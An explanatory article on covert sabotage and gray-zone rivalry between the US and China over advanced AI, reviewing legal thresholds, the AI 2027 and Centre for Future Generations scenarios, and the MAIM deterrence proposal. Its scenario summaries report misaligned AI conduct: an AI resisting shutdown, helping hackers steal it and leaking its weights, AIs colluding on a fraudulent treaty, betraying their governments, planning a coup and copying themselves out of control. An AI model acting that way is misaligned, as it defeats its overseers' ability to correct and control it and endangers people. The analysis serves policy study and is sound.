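# Covert Sabotage and Gray-Zone Competition in Scenarios of AI Rivalry

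## What gray-zone competition means and how AI scenarios use it

Gray-zone competition means hostile acts between states that go beyond ordinary diplomacy and trade but stay below open armed conflict. A government may arm a militia abroad and deny it, jam a neighbor's satellites, or hack its power company, all while maintaining diplomatic relations. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea because many of them expect the United States and China to spy on, hack, and covertly damage each other's AI projects without going to war.

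Western researchers popularized the term "gray zone" in the 2010s, but Chinese and Greek theorists described coercion short of war in the fifth century BCE, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). Congress ordered the lexicon from the Council, which coordinates assessments across the US intelligence community (IC). Before the lexicon, the agencies had no common definition. It places the gray zone between peaceful diplomacy, commerce and human contact on one side and armed conflict on the other. In this zone, states use coercion or subversion, violent or not, in ways that break international norms or exploit the lack of them.

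The Council's account of a gray-zone *campaign* adds that the sponsor intends to stay below sustained combat "both in action and reaction". The sponsor controls its own actions but can only guess how the victim will react.

The term does not imply who is at fault. The Council wrote its definition to fit any country, and it reports that Chinese and Russian leaders regard much of their own conduct as routine statecraft and accuse Washington of acting similarly. Some American papers on AI propose that Washington carry out gray-zone acts.

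### Four kinds of hostile act, and the threshold above them

Espionage is the secret collection of information. For example, a spy service might read the messages of a rival laboratory's engineers or copy the files of a finished AI model, while leaving the laboratory's computers working as before.

Covert sabotage does damage while hiding the cause or who is responsible. The standard example is Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment. A similar attack on an AI project would interfere with training so that the model turned out weaker than it should have, while its engineers blamed their own code.

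An overt cyberattack does visible damage, even if the attacker denies responsibility. In 2007, for example, hostile operations, most of them launched from Russian territory, hit networks across Estonia. Hacking that knocks out a datacenter's cooling or power supply would also count.

An armed attack is the open use of military force, such as an invasion or a missile strike on a datacenter.

Some acts are harder to classify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a standoff in which the threat of sabotage deters any bid for AI dominance. It puts the theft of model files on the same level as covert sabotage. Theft leaves the victim's systems intact, so it fits better under espionage. But a government may well be angrier about losing its lead to theft than about losing a month of computing time to sabotage.

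The threshold of armed conflict is the point at which states treat an act as open use of force and respond militarily. This threshold is partly legal. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack", which most governments take to mean only the graver uses of force. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, the United States alone holds that every use of force is an armed attack and triggers the right of self-defense. The United States, one of the two main AI rivals, therefore claims a right to respond with force at a lower level of provocation than most other states recognize.

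For cyber operations, the governments that have taken a position mostly apply a test of "scale and effects". They ask whether the consequences match those of a conventional attack that would count. If hackers cause the kind of destruction or injury that a bomb would, few dispute the answer. Disruption without destruction is the unsettled part:

- Norway has said that digital sabotage of a power grid or telecommunications network could amount to a use of force.
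- France has said the same of penetrating military systems to compromise its defenses, and it would count some cyberattacks that cause only major economic damage as armed attacks.
- The Dutch foreign ministry observed in 2019 that no international consensus existed on cyberattacks that cause severe harm but no deaths or physical damage.

A spoiled training run destroys nothing physical, so it would land in exactly this disputed territory.

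Practice has been more cautious than doctrine. Delerue (2020) found that no state or international organization had ever publicly and unequivocally called a cyber operation a use of force. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) says that significant cyber and hybrid attacks may count as armed attacks, but that each case is judged separately. The alliance has invoked its mutual-defense clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (Maass, 2025) treats the threshold as a matter of norms, so states can use acts that others do not generally recognize as war with relatively little fear of immediate escalation. This works where everyone knows the norms. Governments have had generations to learn how rivals react to spies in embassies, but they have little comparable experience with sabotage of AI laboratories.

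### Why states act in secret

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Secrecy can still work when attribution succeeds. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) distinguish uncertainty from deniability, which are often confused. Uncertainty is doubt about who did it. Deniability is a political condition in which the attacker has arranged matters so that it can disclaim the act, believably or not. Israel kept silent for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on Syria's al-Kibar nuclear facility, though few people doubted that it was responsible. A victim may also know who attacked it but be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its detection methods or a weakness it has not yet fixed.

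The first reason to keep an operation secret is to be able to deny responsibility for it. A US directive of 1948 required covert operations to be planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were discovered. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that this standard was flimsy from the start, especially for paramilitary operations such as the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. It describes covert action as *unacknowledged* rather than unknown, because the target often knows who is responsible and the pressure depends on that knowledge.

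A covert operation also needs fewer people and less equipment than an open one, and it does less damage to the sponsor's reputation at home and among third countries. Exposure removes part of this advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* argues that each timely public attribution makes the next attack less worthwhile. It also describes a slow response in 2023, when a dragging anchor severed the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Estonia and Finland and a Chinese-flagged ship implicated in the incident reached Russian waters before the authorities could act. They had enough ships to stop it but no agreed plan for doing so.

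The third attraction is a lower risk of retaliation. The best-known argument for this comes from the political scientist Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, discussed in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). Carson holds that states hide their part in a conflict chiefly to keep it limited. Secrecy keeps hawks at home from demanding more and signals to the other side that the intervention is limited. Enemies may even help keep the secret. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union covertly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war and man anti-aircraft guns. American intelligence soon found out, and Washington chose to say nothing.

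By Carson's own count, the argument correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. But they all took place during wars in third countries (Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan), whereas sabotage of an AI project would strike a rival on its own territory.

Sukin and Hedgecock gave US military cadets descriptions of attacks that varied in how deniable they were. Deniable attacks made the cadets *more* likely to favor an escalatory response, though a milder one. The researchers reason that a victim who lets a deniable attack pass invites another. Cadets' survey answers may not reflect what governments do in a crisis, but the result is a reason not to assume that deniability calms the victim.

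### What makes an AI project a target

A project to build the most advanced AI gives a rival a few very valuable targets. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make. The chips sit together in large datacenters and depend on nearby power and cooling. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, are stored in files that a thief can copy. Much of the skill belongs to a small staff, whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit or blackmail. Hendrycks and colleagues add that training runs turn out unpredictably even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage easier to hide. They estimate that burying a datacenter for protection would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. The targets are unlikely to spread out soon. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study by the UK Government Office for Science, projects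 that a few large companies will still dominate frontier AI toward the end of the decade.

The motive for sabotage is fear that advanced AI might give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that others could no longer resist. The literature often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all of it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disputes that either would automatically bring such an advantage, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence. But what the saboteur believes about the danger matters as much to its decision as whether the belief is right.

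### Scenarios and how they sort the future

A scenario is an internally consistent story of a possible future, not a forecast. The author starts with assumptions, such as how fast AI improves, and works out what could plausibly follow.

The Government Office for Science describes in unusual detail how it builds AI scenarios. For its first set, in 2023, it chose five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 possible combinations. Its analysts discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses six factors, including global cooperation, and again presents five scenarios. It attaches no probabilities to any of them. A scenario in which two powers sabotage each other for ten years without fighting therefore shows only that its writer found that combination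 believable, and real governments may behave otherwise.

Writers classify AI scenarios in different ways. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges five scenarios by the speed of progress and by how concentrated control is over the most advanced systems. ISS African Futures, in *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, uses four worlds, two of which, Divided World and World@War, are named for relations between states. Sorting by those relations produces four broad possibilities. Under agreement, the great powers accept common limits on AI and some means of checking compliance. Under managed rivalry, they compete hard but keep talking and observe some restraints. Under covert conflict, they compete and secretly damage each other, and in open war they fight.

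These categories overlap, and a single government could manage a rivalry while also preparing for theft or intervention. A CNAS report recommends that Washington manage its rivalry with Beijing, and notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. It also advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology if China builds it first, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building it.

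### The question, and four conditions for a lasting state

Could two AI rivals, in practice the United States and China, secretly sabotage each other's projects for years without either side stopping, winning outright or going to war? Here, such a contest counts as a lasting state only if it continues because neither side gains by leaving it.

Gray-zone competition over AI can last only if four conditions hold: the acts achieve enough to be worth repeating, the victim does not escalate, the rivals can see enough of each other's projects, and neither rival ever finds waiting intolerable. Most disputes about covert rivalry over AI concern one of these conditions, which can also be used to organize the positions and the evidence.

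The first two are in tension. Dan Reiter, a political scientist who reviewed Carson's book for H-Diplo/ISSF, notes that an intervention can stay covert only while it stays fairly small. China could not have rescued North Korea in 1950 with a hidden force, so it openly sent a huge one and accepted the risk. Sabotage may involve the same tradeoff. An operation that sets a rival back a few days is easy to hide but hardly worth the trouble, while one that sets it back a year is harder to hide and gives the victim a much stronger reason to retaliate. Analysts describe the possible responses using an escalation ladder, which ranks hostile acts from mild to severe. The victim can hold back, respond at the same level or escalate, and the contest lasts only if escalation stays rare.

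A government that cannot tell how far its rival has advanced may attack a harmless project, miss a dangerous one, or assume the worst about both. Espionage, though hostile, can therefore be stabilizing. Misplaced blame is destabilizing, since a laboratory that mistakes its own software fault for sabotage may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

The last condition concerns time. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s for this reason. John Schuessler, another reviewer of Carson's book, remarks that the wars great powers fight in secret are ones they can accept losing, and suggests that this is why they keep them secret. A government convinced that its rival was months from a decisive strategic advantage would not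 accept losing the competition over AI.

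## How published AI scenarios portray sabotage and what follows it

Most published scenarios of an AI race between states begin the covert contest with China stealing a leading American model in 2027. They differ on how Washington reacts, how long the two sides secretly damage each other, and what ends it. Unless they reach a truce, the sabotage doesn't last much more than a year and a half in any scenario.

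The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. It uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain leads the American field, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival.

### The theft of Agent-2 and the reply that fails

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have been stealing OpenBrain's research secrets for years. The model weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. Chinese planners believe they may get only one chance, since OpenBrain will tighten its security once it detects a theft. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while the defenses improve.

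In "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The system triples the pace of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms and hacks almost as well as the best humans. The thieves choose speed over stealth, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Network monitoring software flags the transfer, executives tell the White House, and nobody there doubts that a state was responsible.

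The President authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent in return. By then China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into a single guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant, disconnected it from outside networks and isolated its parts from one another. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. This all happens within about a month, and no fighting follows.

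Both countries respond mostly by defending themselves. The US government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, requires security clearances, and wiretaps employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy in August. China keeps its poorly protected chips out of the national project because it fears American hackers, so the threat of sabotage alone deprives it of some computing power. The theft still helped China far more than the counterattack helped the United States. DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and is two months behind by August 2027.

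In the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), the White House also asks the Pentagon that summer to plan conventional strikes on Chinese datacenters as a last resort. In Beijing, hawks want to move against Taiwan, where one company still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, while Chinese approaches about an arms-control treaty get nowhere. By October, OpenBrain's executives assume that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably take open strikes, which they regard as extreme and unlikely. Hardening has left a government that wants to slow its rival with no options between bombing it and doing very little, and for most of 2027 both governments choose the latter.

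### How the two endings close the covert phase

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The story forks in October, after a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using the system.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. China, three months behind by November and afraid of both American power and the AI itself, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The President sees no reason to stop while the United States is winning. OpenBrain's next system promises "untraceable cyberattacks on China", but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not describe any results from such attacks. An open arms race follows. Through 2028, each side's AI persuades its own generals that the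 other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries fill up with drones and missiles. In 2029 they agree to stop and to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. The deal is a fraud that the two misaligned AIs have arranged between themselves, and in mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone, without the two states ever having fought each other.

The "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead, has the fullest account of the covert contest. By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability behind very strong security. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a "cyberwarfare deadlock". Each side keeps hacking and sabotaging the other, with partial success. DeepCent loses about 25 percent of its speed, partly from the attacks and partly from its own precautions, such as repeatedly testing its training data for tampering. OpenBrain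 loses less because it has more computing power.

A project running at three-quarters speed loses one week in every four, which is a large loss when the rivals are level. By February 2028, after a two-month deadlock, the United States has pulled ahead again, can assign hundreds of thousands of AI agents to disrupt the Chinese zone, and has increased China's slowdown to 40 percent.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* nearly brings a war. China's leaders, who were already preparing to invade Taiwan, consider fighting if they cannot get a mutual slowdown. They fear the American lead more than the cyberattacks. Washington has merged the leading American projects, giving OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power, and Beijing worries it can never catch up. The President presses on, betting that China will not go to war, or that if it does, a deal will be possible before the war turns nuclear.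 China does not go to war. In July 2028, seventeen months after China stole OpenBrain's model, the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, to be enforced by new chips that can run only treaty-abiding systems. The peace is lopsided because DeepCent's AI has secretly betrayed its own government. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that AIs on both sides had planned for years removes the Chinese Communist Party from power.

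This ending depends heavily on the treaty. In December 2027, human diplomats have similar options, including a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides think verification could work, but neither government trusts the other enough to rely on it, and they do nothing. Seven months later, superintelligent negotiators solve the problem in a single round. Readers who doubt that step are left with the situation of early 2028, in which the rival is losing ground, threatening war and out of covert options.

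### More laboratories and a shorter covert phase

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later story by the same group, the AI Futures Project, changes two of the original assumptions. Three American companies are nearly tied, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. States also sabotage each other in this story, but the sabotage soon gives way to open attack.

Here too, China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, and the United States responds by adding security staff and rules. A second theft in October goes undetected because Agent-4, expecting OpenBrain to shut it down, helps Chinese hackers copy it. It also finds an ally in DeepCent's AI. In November, Agent-4 publishes its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that the United States intends to dominate the world. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran and India, refuse American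 inspection and start using it. Some of them launch cyberattacks to slow American AI development. The United States retaliates, but Agent-4 is the better hacker and helps the countries using it recover quickly.

In one scenario, an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates on 4 December. Iran calls the attack a defensive measure against runaway American progress, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, largely on the advice of its own AI, which argues that hostile AIs are steering the other side and do not fear retaliation as human leaders would. By the end of the month, the main powers have signed a treaty that switches off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.

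In the story, an open armed attack does not lead to a general war. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, says in a commentary published with the story that the sequence feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He adds that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs with live players.

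How long this phase lasts depends partly on who the rivals are and how many there are. With two rivals, each government has to judge the patience of one opponent. In this scenario, more than a dozen governments have a powerful AI and reason to fear being left behind, and the least patient of them determines how soon the phase ends. Iran, which has no hope of winning the race, is the one that crosses the threshold.

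### The arms race that ends in war or in a truce

*Advanced AI*, the Centre for Future Generations study by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), describes a similar chain of events in a scenario called Arms Race. The scenario assumes that nobody can verify what anybody else is building. In 2026 the United States sets up a secret government project with its three leading AI companies. China discovers it, pools its own companies and decides to steal American model weights. As in *AI 2027*, China waits for the right moment because it expects to get only one attempt.

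The theft comes in the first half of 2027, with help from an employee who has been inside the company for two years. American intelligence notices quickly but says nothing in public while it starts a counterintelligence drive, prepares tighter export controls and has the military's Cyber Command probe Chinese AI centers for weak points. China catches up completely by June. Fearing that someone has planted flaws in the stolen models, it keeps them out of its military and uses them only to speed up the training of its own. Suspicion of sabotage has some of the same effect here as sabotage itself, much as it does in the data-testing at DeepCent.

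In February 2028 the United States counterattacks, disabling much of the power supply of China's main AI site and setting the project back by one month. The attack is visible enough that China immediately retaliates in kind, disrupting the grids around American datacenters, though backup generators limit the damage. The United States gains only a month after a year of preparation. The steady 25 percent drag in *AI 2027* would cause the same delay in four months.

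Neither blow starts a war. The Chinese President does become more desperate, but because of a projection that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, along with defenses or weapons that would cancel China's nuclear deterrent. In July 2028 he publicly proposes a pause on military AI, tied to China's aims in Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not check compliance. Özcan and colleagues write two endings from this point.

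In "Hot War," Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both militaries have largely automated their command systems, so retaliation takes seconds. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers, and the factories that make the world's best chips catch fire. As the fighting turns against China, it strikes American datacenters with precision weapons. The United States hits Chinese datacenters in return and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. The two countries had attacked each other's AI projects in secret and now do so openly.

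"Multipolar World" starts with a blockade of Taiwan, an American ultimatum and a Chinese nuclear threat. The United States backs down enough to reach a truce. Each side pauses some military AI programs, and third-party auditors move into datacenters and chip factories. Every so often, one country accuses the other of cheating, cyberattacks hit AI infrastructure, and threats of missile strikes follow. Unusually for these scenarios, each crisis passes, because neither side will escalate based on intelligence it cannot verify. After each crisis, the two countries reluctantly give the auditors more authority.

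This ending complicates one of the four conditions for a lasting contest, that rivals must be able to see enough of each other's projects. Here limited visibility keeps the peace, because a government unsure whether its rival has cheated hesitates to start a war over it. That hesitation depends on the rivals having just been through a nuclear standoff that frightened them both and a truce that slowed the race. Before the standoff, the same uncertainty pushed them toward secrecy and preemption. Uncertainty seems to restrain governments that could survive being wrong but provoke those that believe they are about to lose everything.

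### Great-power rivalry with little or no sabotage

The same study includes a scenario, Diplomacy, in which rivalry does not lead to sabotage. An AI copies itself out of its company's control and commits small-scale fraud. Public alarm pushes governments to cooperate, and in 2029 the American and Chinese presidents make a limited bargain. Both countries may keep developing AI internally, but neither will let its companies release more capable models. Each president privately worries about what the other's military is doing in secret.

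In the "Unstable Pause" ending, this arrangement holds until 2031 while trust decays. Military work continues in secret, and some American officials come to believe that it could bring a decisive edge in a conflict over Taiwan within two years. The story still shows no sabotage. In July 2031 a new American President approves a twelve-month "controlled pilot" of advanced research agents in sealed government facilities, and Beijing follows within days. Both governments publicly describe the pilots as confidence-building, while their generals treat them as a race. The story ends with the pause undermined but no war.

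The rivals in "Unstable Pause" have the same motives that drive the Arms Race rivals to theft and sabotage. Each fears the other will gain a decisive lead, and neither can reliably check on the other. But they also have a hotline between their leaders, a shared fear of the AI itself, and a bargain on public releases that each can see the other broadly keeping. Özcan and colleagues evidently think this is enough to keep the competition from turning destructive for two years or more. The weakest point of the ending is that they do not explain why secret services on both sides would leave each other's laboratories alone for so long.

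The other ending, "Licensed Utopia", includes one covert act. In 2032, under a global treaty that licenses advanced AI, a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model's weights. The attack fails, but investigators learn that someone had blackmailed two researchers into giving away important ideas. The treaty countries treat the case as a matter for police and regulators. They suspend new licenses and tighten security, and nobody retaliates.

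The Take-off scenario has the fastest progress in the set, yet theft of model weights plays no part in the race between the two leading companies. The leading Chinese company stays close behind the Americans and gives many of its models away, and by 2028 Washington has largely lost hope of a decisive advantage. Both sides expect rough parity, so neither has much reason to take the risks that the rivals in the Arms Race scenario take.

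### Sabotage as a standing condition

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI. It sorts the possible responses to advanced AI into four regimes rather than telling a month-by-month story. In one regime, "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI development by sabotaging it or threatening to. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff of this kind as a policy, but Barnett and Scher regard it as dangerous, along with every other regime except an internationally agreed halt.

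Their regime needs security strong enough to stop powerful models from spreading, because sabotaging one project achieves little once copies are running elsewhere, but weak enough for a rival's saboteurs to get in. In *AI 2027*, neither condition is met during a single month. OpenBrain's defenses are too weak to keep Agent-2 from being copied, and the Chinese zone's defenses are too strong for the American reply. Later both projects are secure enough to prevent theft but still open to partial disruption, which is roughly what the regime requires, and that is when the deadlock appears. It ends when one side's AI improves faster than the other's. To keep security at the right level for years, neither side's hackers or defenders could ever get far ahead, even as the AI they use keeps changing.

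In all the main scenarios, China is the thief and the United States retaliates. The roles could be reversed, since CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China builds it first. A United States that was behind would have the same motive to steal as China does in these scenarios.

### How long the covert phase lasts

Times in the table start from the first theft or act of sabotage. "Unstable Pause" has neither, so its entry shows how long the uneasy arrangement lasts.

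| Scenario and ending | Covert acts | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Theft of Agent-2; American cyberattacks that fail | From February 2027 until an open arms race replaces it in 2028 | Agreement in 2029, then AI takeover |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | The same, then sabotage in both directions | 17 months | Agreement in July 2028, then American victory around 2030 |
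| AI Futures Project, several laboratories | Two thefts; cyberattacks between the United States and Agent-4's hosts | Less than a year | Drone strike, then agreement in December 2027 |
| Özcan and colleagues, Hot War | Theft; attacks on power supplies | About a year and a half | War in August 2028 |
| Özcan and colleagues, Multipolar World | The same, then repeated cyberattacks during a truce | More than two years, still going on in 2029 | None |
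| Özcan and colleagues, Unstable Pause | Hidden military AI work; no sabotage | 2029 to mid-2031 | None; the pause erodes |
| Özcan and colleagues, Licensed Utopia | One failed theft of weights | A single incident in 2032 | Agreement holds |

States sabotage each other's AI work in five of these seven endings, but only "Multipolar World" treats the sabotage as lasting. In that ending it shrinks to flare-ups during a monitored truce, and the participants hope to escape it within two years by replacing the world's chips with tamper-proof ones.

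More of the scenarios end in agreement than in war, and the outcome depends largely on whether the writers let verification work. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, trusted chips make verification possible, which leads to a treaty. Özcan and colleagues assume that verification is impossible, and their scenarios end in an invasion or a nuclear standoff. Sabotage does not set off the fighting in any of the scenarios. The Chinese landing on Taiwan and the Iranian drone strike both come from fear of where American AI is heading. If the writers are right about that, restraint in choosing covert targets would do little to prevent war, and the fourth condition, that neither side finds waiting intolerable, would matter most.

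### Whether stories favor a dramatic exit

Seven endings by two groups of writers are a small sample, and the story form may bias them. Months in which each side's hackers only slightly delay the other make a dull story, so writers tend to make something bigger happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web version of the same study, says its scenarios were chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to be diverse and to provoke thought. Each one splits into two sharply different paths, which makes an ending where the sabotage simply continues less likely.

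The AI Futures Project's method should reduce this tilt. Its members wrote one period at a time without aiming at an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also included anticlimaxes, as when diplomats in December 2027 consider war, a pause and a joint project, and nothing happens. But they had to be concrete at every step, and their second ending began as an attempt to find a more hopeful outcome.

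The assumed speed of AI progress probably matters more than the form. In *AI 2027*, it takes nine months to get from an AI that outperforms the best programmers to one that outperforms humans at everything, so a covert contest over the latter could not last for years. The forecasters think progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict. If it were five times slower, and the seventeen months between theft and treaty stretched in proportion, the covert phase would last about seven years. The actual stretch would not be proportional, because slower AI progress would not change how long datacenters take to protect or when elections are held, but the covert phase is short largely because of this one uncertain assumption.

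Plateau, a scenario from the European study, offers a partial check because the same people wrote it in the same two-ending format. In it, AI progress stalls, and by 2027 officials in both countries no longer expect the technology to give anyone a decisive military edge. One ending has a wave of AI-assisted hacking, much of it criminal, which governments often tolerate when the victims are their rivals. There is no war or grand treaty, and by 2029 the world has settled into what Özcan and colleagues call an equilibrium of "constant vigilance". Hostile activity below the level of war persists because nobody believes the next year will decide everything.

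None of these stories combines slow AI progress with a determined campaign by one state to sabotage another's AI projects. A covert contest lasting many years would be most likely under those conditions, so its absence from the published endings is weak evidence that it could not happen.

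## The case for a stable standoff kept by the threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known argument that the threat of sabotage could hold an AI race in check. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for AI dominance, because each expects its rivals to disable the attempt.

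Hendrycks and colleagues predict that powerful states will threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone makes this a policy. They recommend that governments accept the situation and make it safer, but say they are not urging anyone to launch attacks. One can believe the prediction and still dislike the recommendation. Barnett and Scher come close to this view. They regard such a standoff as dangerous but write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it may arise by default.

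### From fear of a rival to restraint

A state that watches a rival approach superintelligence faces two dangers. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may build weapons that no other country can counter, perhaps including some that neutralize nuclear deterrents. If the rival loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Either outcome puts the watching state's survival at risk, so it has a reason to stop the project before completion. The rival's promises would do little to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

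The danger comes more from the gap between rivals than from how good either side's AI is. A country can tolerate being a few months behind today. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Research at machine speed could turn a few months' lead into a gap that the trailing country never closes, so they treat starting a recursion as a bid for dominance.

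Proponents also argue that AI projects are easy to damage. The largest datacenters are conspicuous and give off too much heat to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A government could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its project needs to stay ahead. The attacker does not need good AI of its own. Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, since it has no other way to compete.

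A government considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect to spend enormous sums on a project that its rivals will wreck, so it does better to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think this restraint could emerge without a treaty, provided that states recognize their position. The resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence while ordinary uses of AI continue.

### The ladder and its three thresholds

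Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, with thresholds where sabotage begins, where it becomes overt, and where it becomes kinetic, meaning it uses physical force.

Espionage is at the bottom, below all three thresholds. Governments already spy on each other's laboratories, and under MAIM they would also do so to judge whether a project is dangerous enough to attack.

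Covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run, crosses the first threshold, and so does stealing model files. The paper calls an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack." One defender of the paper, replying to critics online, explained that theft serves the same purpose as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals.

Overt sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a datacenter's power supply, crosses the next threshold. The victim can no longer blame its own software, and its leaders may have to respond, especially if their public and allies know about the attack.

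The kinetic threshold separates hacking from strikes on datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI, would go further.

The kinetic threshold is close to the threshold of armed conflict but does not quite match it. On this ladder, a cyberattack that destroys a power plant is overt sabotage, below the kinetic threshold, yet many governments could call it a use of force under the "scale and effects" test. Two rivals using the same ladder could therefore disagree about whether they were at war.

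The escalation ladder lets a state apply pressure in stages. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that is mostly critical of the proposal, acknowledges that this gives the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe. It also acknowledges that an attacker unsure whether mild measures work can try them first.

### Measures to keep the standoff steady

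Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the default standoff to stay safe on its own. They want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that a government that finds saboteurs in its datacenter does not mistake the intrusion for the start of a general war. They also want each side to know that the other is willing to attack, since a threat deters only those who are aware of it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large datacenters in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. A strike on a datacenter in a desert would kill fewer people than one on the edge of a city, and the victim would have less cause to retaliate.

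The most unusual recommendation is that states should agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear exchange it had started. Even a rumor that a rival was moving its computing underground might provoke an attack before the work was finished. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that if Washington wants MAIM to work, it should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can still hack a project has less reason to bomb it.

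Inspections are meant to replace some of the spying. They would let a state check whether a rival's datacenter was serving ordinary customers or running a recursion, and attack only in the second case. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand such access. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't threaten credibly until it can detect violations, and under the proposal it needs the threat to get the access that lets it detect them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with espionage and add verification later. That sequence is possible, but it would make the early years the most dangerous, since governments would be deciding whether to attack when their information was poorest. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a separate dispute over whether outsiders can observe AI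 progress well enough at all.

The measures also require more of the leader than of the laggard. A country that is behind loses little by leaving its datacenters exposed, while a leader that does so gives up its chance of winning. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney describe a different strategy, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress, and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. This would dismantle the standoff. They call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on the rules.

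### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them or has them only doubtfully.

| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually, with no single event to answer |
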